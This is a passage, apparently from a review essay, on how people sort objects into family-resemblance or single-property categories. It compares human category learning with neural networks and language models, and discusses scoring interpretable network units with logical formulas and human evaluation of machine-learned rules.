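The researchers tested the effect of such connections more directly with lists of patients' symptoms. The lists included two pairs of symptoms, and the symptoms in each pair always occurred together. One pair was easy to connect, such as dizziness and earache, which an ear infection could cause. The other was harder to connect, such as a sore throat and a skin rash. People could sort the patients by either pair or by a fifth symptom. Twenty-one people sorted by the pair that was easy to connect, 7 by the other pair and 4 by the fifth symptom. In a similar experiment with descriptions of animals,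 16 of 24 people sorted by the connected pair, such as "brightly colored" and "poisonous", and 5 by the other pair.

Medin and colleagues concluded that a family-resemblance category holds together because people have an idea about what produces its features, so even a family-resemblance sort may depend on a single deeper property. For example, people who grouped the extraverts together described them as "fun to be with", a single property that the researchers had not listed.

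A theme helps only if people recognise it. When the researchers told people that the women with unrelated traits were either spies or truck-stop waitresses, only 4 of 19 sorted by family resemblance, and none did when the wording varied.

### Split first, then place the leftovers

*A Two-Stage Model of Category Construction* (Ahn and Medin, 1992) models people's habit of starting with one property. In the first stage, a person picks the most noticeable property and divides the objects by its extreme values, or by its most common values if the values have no natural order. In the second stage, the person adds each remaining object to one of the groups, often the one it resembles more overall. The model predicts that people will sometimes produce a family-resemblance sort without trying to.

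To test this, Ahn and Medin used starfish-like figures that varied in size, number of arms, type of edge and colour. Each row below shows a set of ten figures, divided by family resemblance.

| Set | One group | The other group |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0000, 0001, 0010, 0100, 1000 | 2222, 2221, 2212, 2122, 1222 |
| B | 0000, 0001, 0020, 0100, 2000 | 2222, 2220, 2212, 2022, 1222 |

Suppose the first digit is size, with 0 for small, 1 for medium and 2 for large. In Set A, a person who starts with size separates four small figures from four large ones. The medium figures, 1000 and 1222, are left over. Each matches one group much better on the other properties, so placing them by resemblance completes the family-resemblance sort. In Set B, the person puts 2000 with the large figures in the first stage because of its size, even though it otherwise looks like the small ones. The second stage doesn't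 move it, so the person never produces the family-resemblance sort. The same thing happens whichever property the person starts with.

Eleven of the 20 people who sorted Set A produced the family-resemblance groups, and none of the 20 who sorted Set B did. Seven of 20 people sorted a third set by family resemblance. This set had less similarity within its groups than Set B but, like Set A, had no extreme value that appeared in both groups. Models that group objects by overall similarity had predicted more family-resemblance sorts for Set B than for the third set.

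The instructions also mattered. When people had to make the groups equal in size, they could no longer put both medium figures from Set A into the same group, and all ten people given Set A sorted by family resemblance, while all ten given Set B still used one property. In another experiment, people could make as many groups as they liked, and nobody sorted any of the sets by family resemblance.

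The model doesn't explain why one property is more noticeable than another, and Ahn and Medin tested it only with meaningless figures. It suggests that people will describe most of the examples in a network's cluster with one property and add an exception or a second condition for the rest.

### Sorting one card at a time

In all these experiments people saw every object at once, which makes it easy to scan for a property that divides them. In 1995 Regehr and Brooks instead laid two prototypes on a table and asked people to place each remaining card with one of them, one card at a time. These people sorted by family resemblance, although others had sorted the same objects by a single property when all the cards were in view.

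Milton and Wills found in *The Influence of Stimulus Properties on Category Construction* that this result depends on the objects. With cards showing four separate geometric shapes, 11 of 14 students sorted by family resemblance, allowing for one mistake. With drawings of butterflies, only 3 of 14 did, and 10 sorted by one property. The numbers were the same for another 14 students who had first matched 20 butterflies into identical pairs. Matching them required noticing all four properties, so the students who then sorted by one property had already noticed the other three.

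Milton and Wills drew butterflies and lampshades either as whole objects or with their parts spaced apart. Across the two experiments, 35 of 60 people sorted by family resemblance when the parts were apart, compared with 15 of 60 when the parts formed a whole. This was surprising because earlier research had found that people rely more on overall similarity when they perceive dimensions as a whole. Milton and Wills suggest that participants checked the features one by one and counted how many matched each prototype, rather than reacting to a general impression, and that this is easier when the parts are apart.

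### Overall similarity can take more effort

If people count features, sorting by overall similarity should take more time and attention than sorting by one property. Milton, Longmore and Wills tested this in *Processes of Overall Similarity Sorting in Free Classification*, using the one-card-at-a-time procedure. Seven of 12 people sorted by overall similarity when they had up to 15 minutes, but only 1 of 12 did when they had 30 seconds. In a second experiment, people sorted drawings of boats by overall similarity in 58% of blocks when they saw each drawing for about four seconds, and in 18% when they saw it for about one second. Overall similarity sorting also fell, from 46% to 17%, when people had to remember six spoken digits.

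Wills, Milton and colleagues report in *Is Overall Similarity Classification Less Effortful Than Single-Dimension Classification?* that people who sorted by overall similarity from the start had larger working memory capacities than those who started by sorting on one property. Telling people to be meticulous also made sorting by overall similarity more common.

Well-known studies from the 1980s found that hurried or distracted people rely more on overall similarity. In the usual task, people saw three objects and chose the two that went together best. Two of the objects were identical on one dimension, and a different pair was fairly similar on both. Wills and colleagues object that the identical dimension changed unpredictably from trial to trial, so always choosing the identical pair meant checking both dimensions every time and saved no effort.

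In two further experiments, Milton and colleagues found that sorting by overall similarity did not rise steadily as people had longer to look. People may be more likely to sort this way when they form a very quick impression or count carefully, and more likely to sort by one property when they have an intermediate amount of time.

### Recognising a good grouping

People may be able to appreciate a family-resemblance category that they would not have created themselves. In *Family Resemblance in Unsupervised Categorization*, Patterson, Snoddy and Kurtz (2019) had 140 students sort five sets of objects and also choose between two finished sorts of each set. Of the students' own sorts, 98% used one property and 0.2% followed family resemblance. When choosing between finished sorts, they picked family resemblance slightly more often than the one-property sort.

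A separate group of 108 students had shown the same preference, but it disappeared in an experiment with 363 people. That experiment asked people to explain some of their choices, which may have favoured sorts that are easy to put into words. People still clearly preferred a family-resemblance sort to one with no discernible structure. So they can see such a structure when someone else has arranged the objects, even if they don't reliably prefer it.

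### Culture and wording

In 2002 Norenzayan and colleagues reported that European Americans were more likely than East Asians to classify objects by a rule about one property. Their participants decided which of two existing groups a new object went with, rather than creating the groups themselves.

Murphy, Bosch and Kim (2017), in *Do Americans Have a Preference for Rule‐Based Classification?*, used the same method in five experiments with American students and people recruited online. The Americans consistently preferred overall similarity. In a sixth experiment, with Korean students, most answers followed the rule when the instructions were about classification, and similarity when they were about similarity. The Americans showed no such difference and used similarity more than the Koreans did overall.

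These results cast doubt on the idea that Americans generally prefer rules, but they don't conflict with the 1987 experiments. Choosing between existing groups is closer to the task in which Patterson and colleagues also found some preference for family resemblance.

### Do people agree?

People who each sort by a single property may still disagree about which one to use. Of the 19 people who sorted the six-property animals this way, 10 used head shape, 3 body markings, 3 the smile, 2 the number of antennae and 1 the tail. People agreed even less on how to sort the three-valued animals. The 41 people came up with 19 different sorts, and only eight people made the most common one.

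In 2011 Pothos and colleagues had 169 people sort nine sets of objects without feedback and measured how much they agreed. For some sets, more than 50 people produced exactly the same grouping, while for others no grouping appeared more than two or three times. Agreement depended more on how close together the members of each group were than on how far apart the groups were. A tight cluster in a network might therefore be easier for people to find than a loose but well-separated one, if the inputs also look alike to people.

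### Naming what a cluster has in common

Suppose a network's cluster has the same structure as the first group of cartoon animals, and people see some of its members without being told what the network responds to. These experiments predict that many people will name one noticeable property and miss the rest of the concept. The experiments did not test this prediction on clusters from a network.

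Showing only a few examples would make the mistake more likely. Each animal in the group lacks at most one of the typical features, so a person who sees three of them will always find a feature they share, even though no feature is common to all five.

The resulting description can also look better than it is, because someone who says the group consists of animals with round heads will classify eight of the ten animals correctly. A researcher can detect the error by testing the description on inputs that have the named property but few of the other typical features, and on inputs that lack only the named property.

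People who don't discover a concept when sorting freely may still be able to learn it. In 1994, nearly all the students who were taught Type IV, another family-resemblance category, mastered it with feedback. Learners who get feedback find out that "round head" is wrong for some animals, which they can't find out from a free sort. An experimenter could therefore ask people to describe a cluster, teach it to them with feedback, and then test them on new inputs. People who first named a single property but later sorted the exceptions correctly would have learned a concept they hadn't discovered on their own.

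Researchers who only want a description could ask several people and compare their answers. If one mentions the head, another the markings and a third the tail, each may have found part of the same family resemblance. It would also help to show each input beside a typical member and a typical non-member, allow plenty of time, and ask people who know the subject well enough to see why the features might go together.

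## Whether neural networks and language models find the same categories hard

A trained network contains the concepts that its training made easy to form. If the categories that are hard for people are also hard for networks, people should be able to learn most of those concepts. If networks easily learn categories that people find hard, many of the concepts they form will probably be hard for people too. A category counts as hard for a network if the network needs a lot of training or many examples to learn it, or still makes errors after training.

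### Networks without preferred dimensions

Kruschke's *Dimensional Attention Learning in Models of Human Categorization* reports an experiment in which people learned categories that depend on one dimension much more easily than categories that combine two. Standard networks lack this advantage. Kruschke's *Human Category Learning* (1993) showed that, unlike people, they do not attend selectively to dimensions. These networks learn by *backpropagation*. After each answer, the training procedure works backwards from the error to calculate how much each weight contributed, then changes the weights slightly to reduce the error.

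This procedure does not favour the dimensions that the experimenter chose. For the striped disks, we can measure width (x₁) and tilt (x₂) from their midpoints, so that 0 is average. Each unit in the network's first layer computes a weighted sum, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. A unit needs weights such as (1, 0) to separate wide stripes from narrow ones, and weights such as (0.7, −0.7) for the diagonal boundary. The weights start out random, and on average they are no closer to the first pair than to the second.

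The rest of training treats the two categories equally as well. Write w for a unit's weights, x for the input, δ for the error signal that reaches the unit and η for the size of each step. One step of backpropagation turns w into w + ηδx. Now let R rotate both the disks on the graph and the starting weights by 45 degrees. Every weighted sum stays the same, so the network gives the same answers and receives the same error signals. Its next step is

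Rw + ηδ(Rx) = R(w + ηδx),

which is the original step, rotated. The two networks therefore make the same errors throughout training. If the starting weights favour no direction, a rotated set is as likely as the original one, so on average a network learns the diagonal category as fast as the one-dimensional category. In this respect it resembles pigeons and rats more than people.

The argument has exceptions. Some training methods adjust the step size separately for each weight, which gives the original axes a special role. A network that receives images through filters, or text as separate words, may also have preferred directions because of the form of its input.

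Kruschke's remedy was a network called ALCOVE, which learns how much attention to give each dimension. Each of its hidden units stands for a remembered exemplar and responds more strongly to objects that resemble it. With two dimensions, the response of unit j is

aⱼ = e^(−c(α₁|x₁ − mⱼ₁| + α₂|x₂ − mⱼ₂|)),

where mⱼ₁ and mⱼ₂ are the exemplar's values, α₁ and α₂ are the attention strengths, and c determines how quickly the response falls as objects become less similar. As Kruschke explains, ALCOVE learns the attention strengths from its errors, just as it learns the weights that connect exemplars to categories.

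If only width matters, the network can ignore tilt by reducing α₂ to zero. It can't do the same for the diagonal category, because it would have to ignore the sum of width and tilt and attend only to the difference, and the sum has no attention strength of its own.

ALCOVE shares the human advantage because its designer chose which dimensions would get an attention strength. No one makes that choice for an ordinary network, so little steers it toward forming concepts along the dimensions that people attend to.

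### Two kinds of learning in one network

Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025), in *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks*, made a similar comparison with transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. The objects had two features with eight possible values each. In one version a single feature determined the category, and in the other the boundary was diagonal, so the category depended on both features. Transformers that learned by changing their weights mastered both versions and did only slightly better when one feature was enough.

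A transformer can also learn without changing its weights. In *in-context learning*, it receives labelled examples as part of its input and uses them to classify a new case. It acquires this ability from earlier training on many different tasks. Russin and colleagues trained transformers on many one-feature categories and then froze the weights. The transformers could learn a new one-feature category from 32 examples in the input, but they did poorly on diagonal categories. They may have found one-feature categories easier simply because they had been trained on them.

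Two language models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, showed a similar preference without any special practice. They had to predict the positions of coloured animals on a grid after seeing nine of the 25 combinations. They did well when colour determined one coordinate and the animal determined the other, but much worse when Russin and colleagues rotated the grid so that changing either feature changed both coordinates. Both models are several generations old, and newer ones may handle the rotated grid better. The text also made the preferred dimensions obvious, since colour and animal were separate words.

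When a network can learn both in context and by changing its weights, failures of in-context learning produce large errors, which cause large changes to the weights. Russin and colleagues used this to reproduce the finding that people learn one-dimensional categories better when the examples of each category are grouped together, and diagonal categories better when the examples are mixed. A single network produced both effects, although psychologists had taken such differences as evidence for two learning systems.

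A network forms its lasting concepts by changing its weights, and this kind of learning barely favoured categories defined by one dimension over those with a diagonal boundary. A language model might therefore favour human dimensions when it learns from examples in a prompt, yet have some internal concepts that combine several of those dimensions.

### Short rules are easier for networks too

Networks are more like people in how they respond to rule length. Carcassi and Szymanik (2022), in *Neural Networks Track the Logical Complexity of Boolean Concepts*, trained 25 small networks on each category that four binary features allow. Four features give 16 objects and therefore 2¹⁶ = 65,536 categories, so they trained more than 1.6 million networks in all. They measured difficulty by average error over the course of training.

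They then compared this difficulty with the length of the shortest formula for each category. Because length depends on which operators a formula may use, they repeated the comparison for 358 sets of operators. The rank correlation was always positive, ranging from 0.22 to 0.77. It was much lower for sets that included exclusive-or or its opposite, "if and only if". These operators allow short formulas for odd-even patterns, which were hard for the networks to learn, as they are for people.

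Carcassi and Szymanik collected no human data and used only one network design. They measured how fast a network fits a category, not how well it extends the category to new objects. Still, they trained networks on every possible category of this size, so the result can't come from a lucky choice of categories.

Abbe and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks*, suggest a reason for such a bias. They propose that error-driven training tends to favour functions of low *degree*, where the degree is the largest number of features that the function multiplies together. To apply this to the six SHJ types, let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be +1 for large, black and square objects and −1 for small, white and triangular ones. The following functions are then +1 for members and −1 for non-members:

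| Type | Function | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| I | x₃ | 1 |
| II | x₂x₃ | 2 |
| IV | ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃) | 3 |
| VI | x₁x₂x₃ | 3 |

A network that learns low-degree parts first should learn Type I quickly and Type VI slowly, as people do. But it should also do well on Type IV early in training, because x₁ + x₂ + x₃ alone has the right sign for all eight objects. Type II has no first-degree part. The proposal therefore implies that an ordinary network finds Type IV easier than Type II, while people usually find Type II easier when they can attend to each dimension separately. This fits another of Kruschke's 1993 findings, that standard networks can be too sensitive to linear boundaries.

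### Simpler explanations of the same examples

In-context learning seems to favour simplicity as well. Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, trained transformers on sequences of symbols from two kinds of source. The probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the last symbol in the simple kind, and on the last three in the complex kind. Any simple source is equivalent to a complex one whose probabilities don't vary with the two earlier symbols, so a sequence from a simple source is compatible with both kinds.

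After training, the transformers used the simple explanation when it was sufficient and the complex one when it was needed. Deora and colleagues explain this with Bayes' theorem:

P(kind | sequence) ∝ P(kind) × P(sequence | kind)

With three symbols, a simple source has three sets of probabilities, one for each possible last symbol, and a complex source has 27. The complex source can produce many more patterns, so it assigns less probability to any particular simple pattern. This creates a preference for simplicity even if both kinds of source are equally common in training.

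Deora and colleagues also gave GPT-4 strings of 0s and 1s whose labels could be produced either by copying the first digit or by taking the majority of the second, fourth and fifth digits. GPT-4 consistently copied the first digit. Language models have shown a similar preference with numerical concepts, which they learn more easily from examples when a simpler formula can express the concept.

People looking for a property shared by a group of objects would probably also notice the first digit sooner. But copying a digit is simple only because the digits arrive one by one. If each string came as a picture or a sum, the same rule could be hard to find.

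### Networks that match people's answers

Researchers can also train a network to reproduce the human order of difficulty. In *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025) asked the language model Claude 2 to invent about 10,000 everyday classification problems, such as judging whether a food is healthy from its sodium, fat and protein. They trained a transformer on these problems until it could learn new ones in context, then gave it the six types.

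The types were difficult for the transformer in the same order as for people. The researchers adjusted one setting, the randomness of its answers, to match the human data, but did not train it on human answers. Its learning curves differed from the human curves by a mean squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.26 for a model trained on artificial problems with hand-made statistics. The transformer best predicted the individual answers of an estimated 43% of people, compared with 41% for an older psychological model.

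The contrast between 0.03 and 0.26 suggests that the human-like order came from the problems used in training. These problems used properties that people already have names for, such as sodium, fat and protein, and usually only a few properties mattered in each. A transformer trained on such problems can learn to detect the kinds of pattern people look for. Jagadish and colleagues also tested language models directly as models of human behaviour, and these fitted people's answers less well than their transformer did.

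Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026), in *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, built in human preferences more explicitly. They first trained a transformer to imitate the Bayesian rule model of Goodman and colleagues on a million artificial tasks, then trained it further on the answers of people who had learned Types I to IV. The table compares how well different models predicted the answers of people left out of the training data. Each score is the sum of the log probabilities the model assigned to the actual answers, so scores closer to zero are better.

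| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Bayesian rule model | −5,554.4 |
| Transformer trained only to imitate the rule model | −5,601.1 |
| Transformer trained only on people's answers | −5,924.7 |
| Transformer trained on both | −5,260.8 |

Training a network only on people's answers, the usual approach, did worst. The data came from just 96 people, apparently too few for the network to learn a preference for short rules from their answers alone. After both stages, the transformer relied on single-feature rules more than the rule model did, especially when it imitated younger participants early in learning.

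Lake and colleagues then trained the transformer on answers from Lewandowsky's replication and tested it on the other study, which used different instructions and presentation. It scored −5,331.1, close to the −5,298.7 scored by a version trained on that other study. The transformer had therefore learned something about how people approach these categories, not just the details of one experiment.

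Neither result shows that ordinary networks learn categories as people do. The human-like preferences came from everyday problems in one case, and from a psychological theory and people's answers in the other. Lake and colleagues also say that people do not acquire their preferences through the two-stage procedure used in their study. The same caution applies to the small networks in the 2026 training-order experiment.

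### Similar accuracy, different rules

A model that sorts objects as well as people do may still be using different rules. In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) gave language models the "wudsy" task that Piantadosi and colleagues had given to people. The models read descriptions such as "medium blue rectangle" instead of seeing pictures, and were shown the correct labels for all earlier objects. The table shows accuracy on the last quarter of the objects.

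| Learner | Rules about an object's own features | Rules that compare objects |
|---|---|---|
| People | 93% | 79% |
| GPT-4 | 99% | 74% |
| Gemma-7B | 97% | 78% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 95% | 75% |
| GPT-3.5 | 86% | 70% |

Both the models and the people did worse on rules that compare objects. The models are old, so their errors are weak evidence about what current models can learn, but the experiment also examined how they reached their answers.

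In a second experiment, Loo and colleagues asked GPT-4 to state its rule before labelling each new set. For rules about an object's own features, its labels agreed with its stated rule 96.3% of the time. But its final stated rule fitted all the correct labels for only 15 of the 34 rules (44%), while the best rule in the Bayesian model did so for 28 (82%). GPT-4 still labelled 93% of the objects in the last quarter correctly.

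GPT-4's rules were often long lists of special cases. When the correct rule was "blue or small", its answer was small triangles or rectangles, which fitted only 70% of the labels. It found no good approximation to any of the three exclusive-or rules. When the rule was "one of the smallest", its final statement combined large objects, medium triangles, and small rectangles or triangles, and fitted 35% of the labels. None of its final statements compared one object with another.

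People's descriptions of the switches and the light suggest that they may do something similar. Loo and colleagues suggest that people might also add conditions to cope with new examples. Piantadosi's participants described their rules too vaguely for a comparison. However, people reached high accuracy on "same colour as another object", while Gemma-7B stayed near chance even after extra training on people's answers.

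That extra training otherwise brought Gemma-7B very close to people. It explained 84.8% of the variation in people's answers to new sequences of objects, significantly more than the Bayesian rule model did. When Loo and colleagues trained it on the correct answers instead, it became more accurate (93%) but less like people, explaining only 57.6% of the variation.

Training on people's answers also helped with 20 rules that Loo and colleagues had left out of training, but these shared parts with the training rules. It did not help with two rules about which colour was most or least common in a set, an idea that none of the training rules used. A model that imitates people on familiar kinds of concept may therefore predict poorly how people will respond to an unfamiliar one.

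### Learning the items without the structure

Fine-tuned language models can also learn every training item but miss the structure that connects them. In *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't*, Han and McClelland (2025) taught people and three language models an invented ranking of five famous Americans by chess skill. The training statements compared only neighbours in the ranking and always named the two people in the same order. The test reversed the order and also included pairs further apart in the ranking.

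Of the 72 participants, 54 learned the training statements well enough to take part in the comparison. They averaged 90% on the test when the ranking put Einstein above Elvis Presley, and 86% when it put Presley above Einstein. The language models learned the training statements perfectly but averaged only 79% and 73% on the test. They fell to chance on reversed statements. They did better when the training statements were in the prompt, but still not as well as people.

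Many participants turned the separate statements into a single ranked list without being told to, and these participants scored close to 100% on every kind of test question. The models did not form such a list on their own, but they could match these participants' scores when the prompt included one.

This result shows why a network's success on its training items is poor evidence that it has formed the concept a person would form from them. This was a ranking task, though, so fine-tuned models may not learn categories in the same piecemeal way.

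### Simple rules on unfamiliar properties

People and networks both seem to tend toward short rules and have difficulty with odd-even patterns. People also tend toward rules about one human dimension at a time, but networks do not reliably do so. Concepts that are simple only in terms of a network's own features, like "match", may therefore be common. People should have trouble with these concepts because the properties are unfamiliar, even when the rule connecting them is short.

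Language models may be a partial exception, since they learn from text whose words already reflect the categories people use. The experiments with coloured animals and "wudsy" objects can't show whether the models would have identified the relevant dimensions without being given them, because the descriptions named those dimensions.

Pictures would allow a better test. A researcher could train a network on images of disks that the rules "wide" and "more wide than tilted" label the same way, then test it on disks that the rules label differently. People should mostly choose the rule about width. If networks often choose "more wide than tilted", the researcher could teach people the networks' version of the category and measure how much harder it is to learn than the width rule. None of the experiments described here taught people a network's version and measured this.

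## Scoring a network's learned feature with the psychological measures

Measures such as rule length and linear separability apply to categories described by features that people can see, but a unit in a network comes without such a description. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020), Mu and Andreas introduced a way to write one by searching for the logical formula, built from ordinary words, that best matches the unit's behaviour.

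### Finding a formula for a unit

Mu and Andreas studied a network trained to recognise the scene in a photograph. Its last convolutional layer has 512 units, and each unit produces a map of how strongly it responds to each part of the picture. They ran the network on photographs in which people had marked the areas covered by 1,105 labels for scenes, objects, parts and colours. They counted each unit as on wherever its response was among its strongest 0.5%, and off everywhere else.

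A formula also picks out a set of places. "Water and not blue", for example, picks out everything labelled as water but not as blue. The score for a formula is its *intersection over union*, or IoU:

IoU = (places where the unit is on and the formula is true) / (places where at least one of these holds)

An IoU of 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no overlap. With 1,105 labels and three ways to join them ("and", "or" and "and not"), there are about 12 billion formulas with three labels, too many to try one by one, so Mu and Andreas used a *beam search*. It scores each label on its own, keeps the best 10, extends each of these with every other label, keeps the best 10 again, and repeats until the formulas reach a maximum length.

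For unit 483, the label "water" has an IoU of 0.14 and "river" has 0.08. "Water or river" scores 0.15, and "(water or river) and not blue" scores 0.16. Longer formulas sometimes change the interpretation completely. The best single label for unit 106 is "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The score rises to 0.12 with three labels and 0.17 with ten, and the unit then appears to respond to sports fields in general, except football fields.

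The average IoU rose from 0.059 with one label to 0.099 with up to ten, and longer formulas added little. Even 0.099 is low, since it means that if a unit and its formula pick out equally many places, the formula covers only 18% of the unit's places.

### Later versions of the method

A beam search can miss the best formula because it may discard a label that looks poor at first but would be useful later. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, developed a search that always finds the best formula of a given length. The beam search had returned a different formula for 9%, 23% and 39% of the units in three image networks. But the improvement was small. In the network with the fewest differences, the optimal search raised the average IoU for the affected units from 0.073 to 0.077.

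The new search also showed that a formula can imply something that no photograph tests. The beam search described one unit as "(ball pit or flower) and not dining room", which suggests that the unit doesn't respond to ball pits in dining rooms. No photograph showed a ball pit in a dining room, so "(flower and not dining room) or ball pit" has the same IoU without that untested claim.

La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, removed the need for people to label the photographs. A user supplies any list of words, and a second network marks where each one applies. On photographs that people had already labelled, the resulting formulas fitted the units about as well as formulas based on the human labels.

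Such formulas suit image networks best, because they require pictures with marked regions. For language models, *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) introduces a structured way to describe the texts that activate a feature. A description can include an exact string, any form of a word, a category such as colours, a context such as politics, or several of these combined. The features came from a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network trained to rebuild another network's activations by combining a few directions at a time from a large set.

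Boggust and colleagues use the number of components in a feature's description as a rough measure of the feature's complexity. In the GPT-2 and Gemma 2 families of language models, the average number rose from early to later layers. If features with more components are harder to learn, people should have more trouble learning features from later layers, but the study did not test this.

### Three units compared

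The table below scores three units as if their formulas described them perfectly. The *water unit* is unit 483. The *mixed unit* is unit 314 from the same network, with the formula "operating room or castle or bathroom". The *odd-even unit* is invented. It responds when an odd number of the three visible features a, b and c are present, as in Type VI. The calculations assume that all eight combinations of a unit's three features are equally common.

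| Measure | Water unit | Mixed unit | Odd-even unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literals in the shortest formula | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Combinations that are members | 3 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Features in the largest interaction | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Size of that interaction (at most 4) | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Linearly separable? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mental models | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Average features on which two members agree | 1.67 of 3 | 1.29 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
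| Fit with dimensions people see | Good: a substance and its colour | Poor: familiar scenes with no obvious link | Poor: visible features, but the odd-even pattern isn't visible |

The water unit and the mixed unit tie on formula length, interactions and linear separability, but people will probably find the mixed unit harder to learn. Its members are the larger set, which the parity effect predicts will make it harder. It also requires one more mental model, and its members have less in common.

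The difference in resemblance is probably larger than the table shows. Rivers look like other water in many ways that the formula leaves out, so a person could learn the water unit as "water that isn't blue". Operating rooms, castles and bathrooms don't resemble each other in this way, so a learner may have to remember three separate cases.

The parity effect's prediction depends on how the experimenter chooses the pictures. Most photographs show none of the three scenes, so in a natural mixture the mixed unit's members would be the smaller set. The parity effect would then no longer make the mixed unit harder to learn, but the lack of resemblance still would.

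The odd-even unit scores as the hardest on every measure except the number of members. But the usual search could never find its formula, which has to include each feature more than once. La Rosa and Gilpin explain that searches normally add labels one at a time and use each label only once.

The best formula the search could find for this unit is "a or b or c". It is true of seven combinations, including all four members, so its IoU is 4/7, or 0.57. Most real units score far lower, so a researcher would have little reason to doubt the formula, and would give the odd-even unit the same kind of formula as the mixed unit. The error would matter little if a, b and c rarely appeared together, because "an odd number of them" and "any of them" would then nearly always agree.

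The same restriction makes every formula from such a search linearly separable. Each new label can override all the earlier ones. For example, adding "or castle" makes every castle a member, and adding "and not blue" excludes everything blue. A weighted sum can do the same if each new label has a weight large enough to outweigh the earlier ones. For the water unit, weights of 1 for water, 1 for river and −2 for blue work with a cut-off of ½. The formula's linear separability therefore reflects the search method and doesn't show that the unit itself is linearly separable.

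Formula length has a similar problem. The search maximizes overlap, and adding a label usually increases it, so most formulas will probably be as long as the researcher allows, often three labels. The number of labels a unit needs to reach a fixed IoU would be a more informative score, though some units may never reach it.

### How much of a unit the formula captures

The scores in the table describe formulas, but a person who learns from examples would be learning what the unit does, which can be very different. In their work with open vocabularies, La Rosa and Gilpin divided each unit's responses into five ranges, from weak to strong. Formulas based on human labels covered an average of 35% of the activation in the weakest range and 18% in the strongest. In the strongest range, the unit responded in only 14% of the area the formula picked out.

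The remaining activation may be noise, or it may follow a pattern that the labels can't express. Mu and Andreas noticed that unit 102 responds to vertical rails. The list had no label for these, so the unit's formula is "cradle or autobus or fire escape", which looks as arbitrary as the mixed unit's. A person who sees the rails needs only one property, so the formula makes the unit look much harder to learn than it is.

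Such cases seem to be common. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units and judged that 88 responded to a meaningful combination of labels, while the other 40 responded to at least some unrelated things. For 28 of the 88, the pictures had something visible in common even though the words in the formula did not. A person can tell these units from the mixed ones by looking at the pictures, but not by the length of the formula.

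Adding words to the list can help. La Rosa and Gilpin found a unit that seemed to respond to shops or shop windows, but the original labels included neither, so the search returned "trade name" and similar labels. When they added the missing words, the new formula included them and its IoU rose. Someone had to recognise the pattern before adding a word for it, so this works only for concepts that a person has already grasped.

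If no formula fits a unit, we can't score it. La Rosa and Gilpin follow earlier work in treating a unit as uninterpretable if its best IoU is below 0.04. Such a unit isn't necessarily hard to learn, since people can learn some categories well without a verbal rule.

Even when an exact formula exists, it may be useless to a person. *A polynomial-size logical twin for neural networks* (2026) describes a method that translates certain networks completely into logic by translating each unit and joining the results. The translation grows in proportion to the network rather than exponentially, but it is still far too long for anyone to read.

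Describing features one at a time may also miss concepts that depend on several of them. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) examined which sparse-autoencoder features were active together as the meaning of a text changed in controlled ways. Changes in the set of active features did not match changes in the human concepts. A person could therefore learn every feature in the set and still not know what the network represents with them together.

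Some easily described units are not worth learning. Mu and Andreas also studied a network that classifies whether one sentence follows from another. One of its units tended to respond when the first sentence contained "man" and the second did not, and it pushed the network towards predicting a contradiction. The better a short formula fitted a unit in this network, the less accurate the network was when that unit was active (r = −0.60). In the image network, the correlation was positive (r = 0.31).

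### Using a rule that stays on the screen

Even a formula that fits perfectly takes effort to use. *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) measured which kinds of complexity make a set of rules slow to apply. The researchers wrote the rules by hand but told participants that a machine had learned how to treat sick aliens or what food the aliens liked. Each line of a rule set linked conditions to acceptable drugs or foods.

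The researchers varied the number of lines (2, 5 or 10) and the number of terms in each line's output (2 or 5). They also varied how many new intermediate concepts the rules used (1, 3 or 5) and how often the features of the current case appeared in the rules (2 to 5 times). Participants had to choose a suitable drug or food, check a suggested one, or say whether changing one condition would affect whether the suggestion was right.

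Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people online, 150 for each of six experiments, but analysed only 367 of them. They excluded most of the others for failing the practice questions. The table shows how many seconds each change added to the time people took to answer correctly.

| Change to the rules | Medical version | Food version |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| One more term in each output | 2.4 | 1.6 |
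| One more new concept | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Defining new concepts separately instead of writing them out | 13.0 | 7.9 |
| One more repetition | 1.9 | 0.9 |

New concepts slowed people most, and this effect was significant in both versions. The effects of length were significant in only one version, and repetition had no significant effect in either. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) had already reported the same pattern, in which extra lines and new concepts slowed people more than repetition did.

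None of these kinds of complexity had a significant effect on accuracy. Participants knew that accuracy mattered more than speed, so they may have avoided errors by taking longer. But they made significantly more errors when they had to work out the effect of changing a condition than when they only had to choose a drug or food.

People were faster when a new concept was written out in full wherever it appeared than when it had a name and a separate definition. Participants had no time to become familiar with the names, so they still had to look up each definition. This would explain why the names didn't help, despite the finding that chunks make complex material easier. Naming a group of features is therefore unlikely to make a network's formula easier to use until people have learned the name.

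The results also suggest that literal counts may be a poor guide to how long it takes to apply a written rule. The odd-even formula has ten literals because it repeats three features, and repetition made little difference in this study. But Lage and colleagues didn't test odd-even rules, and their participants never had to discover or remember a rule.

### Learning from a machine's explanation

*Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment on game strategies in which people did have to remember what they had learned. The game was a disguised version of noughts and crosses in which players took territories on three islands and won by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. A computer program had learned rules for positions that a player could win in one, two or three moves.

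Participants chose moves in 15 positions, trained on nine others and then chose moves in 15 more. Everyone saw the right answers during training, and half also saw explanations based on the program's rules. The main analysis covered 58 people recruited online, 29 in each group, whose scores before training were neither very high nor very low.

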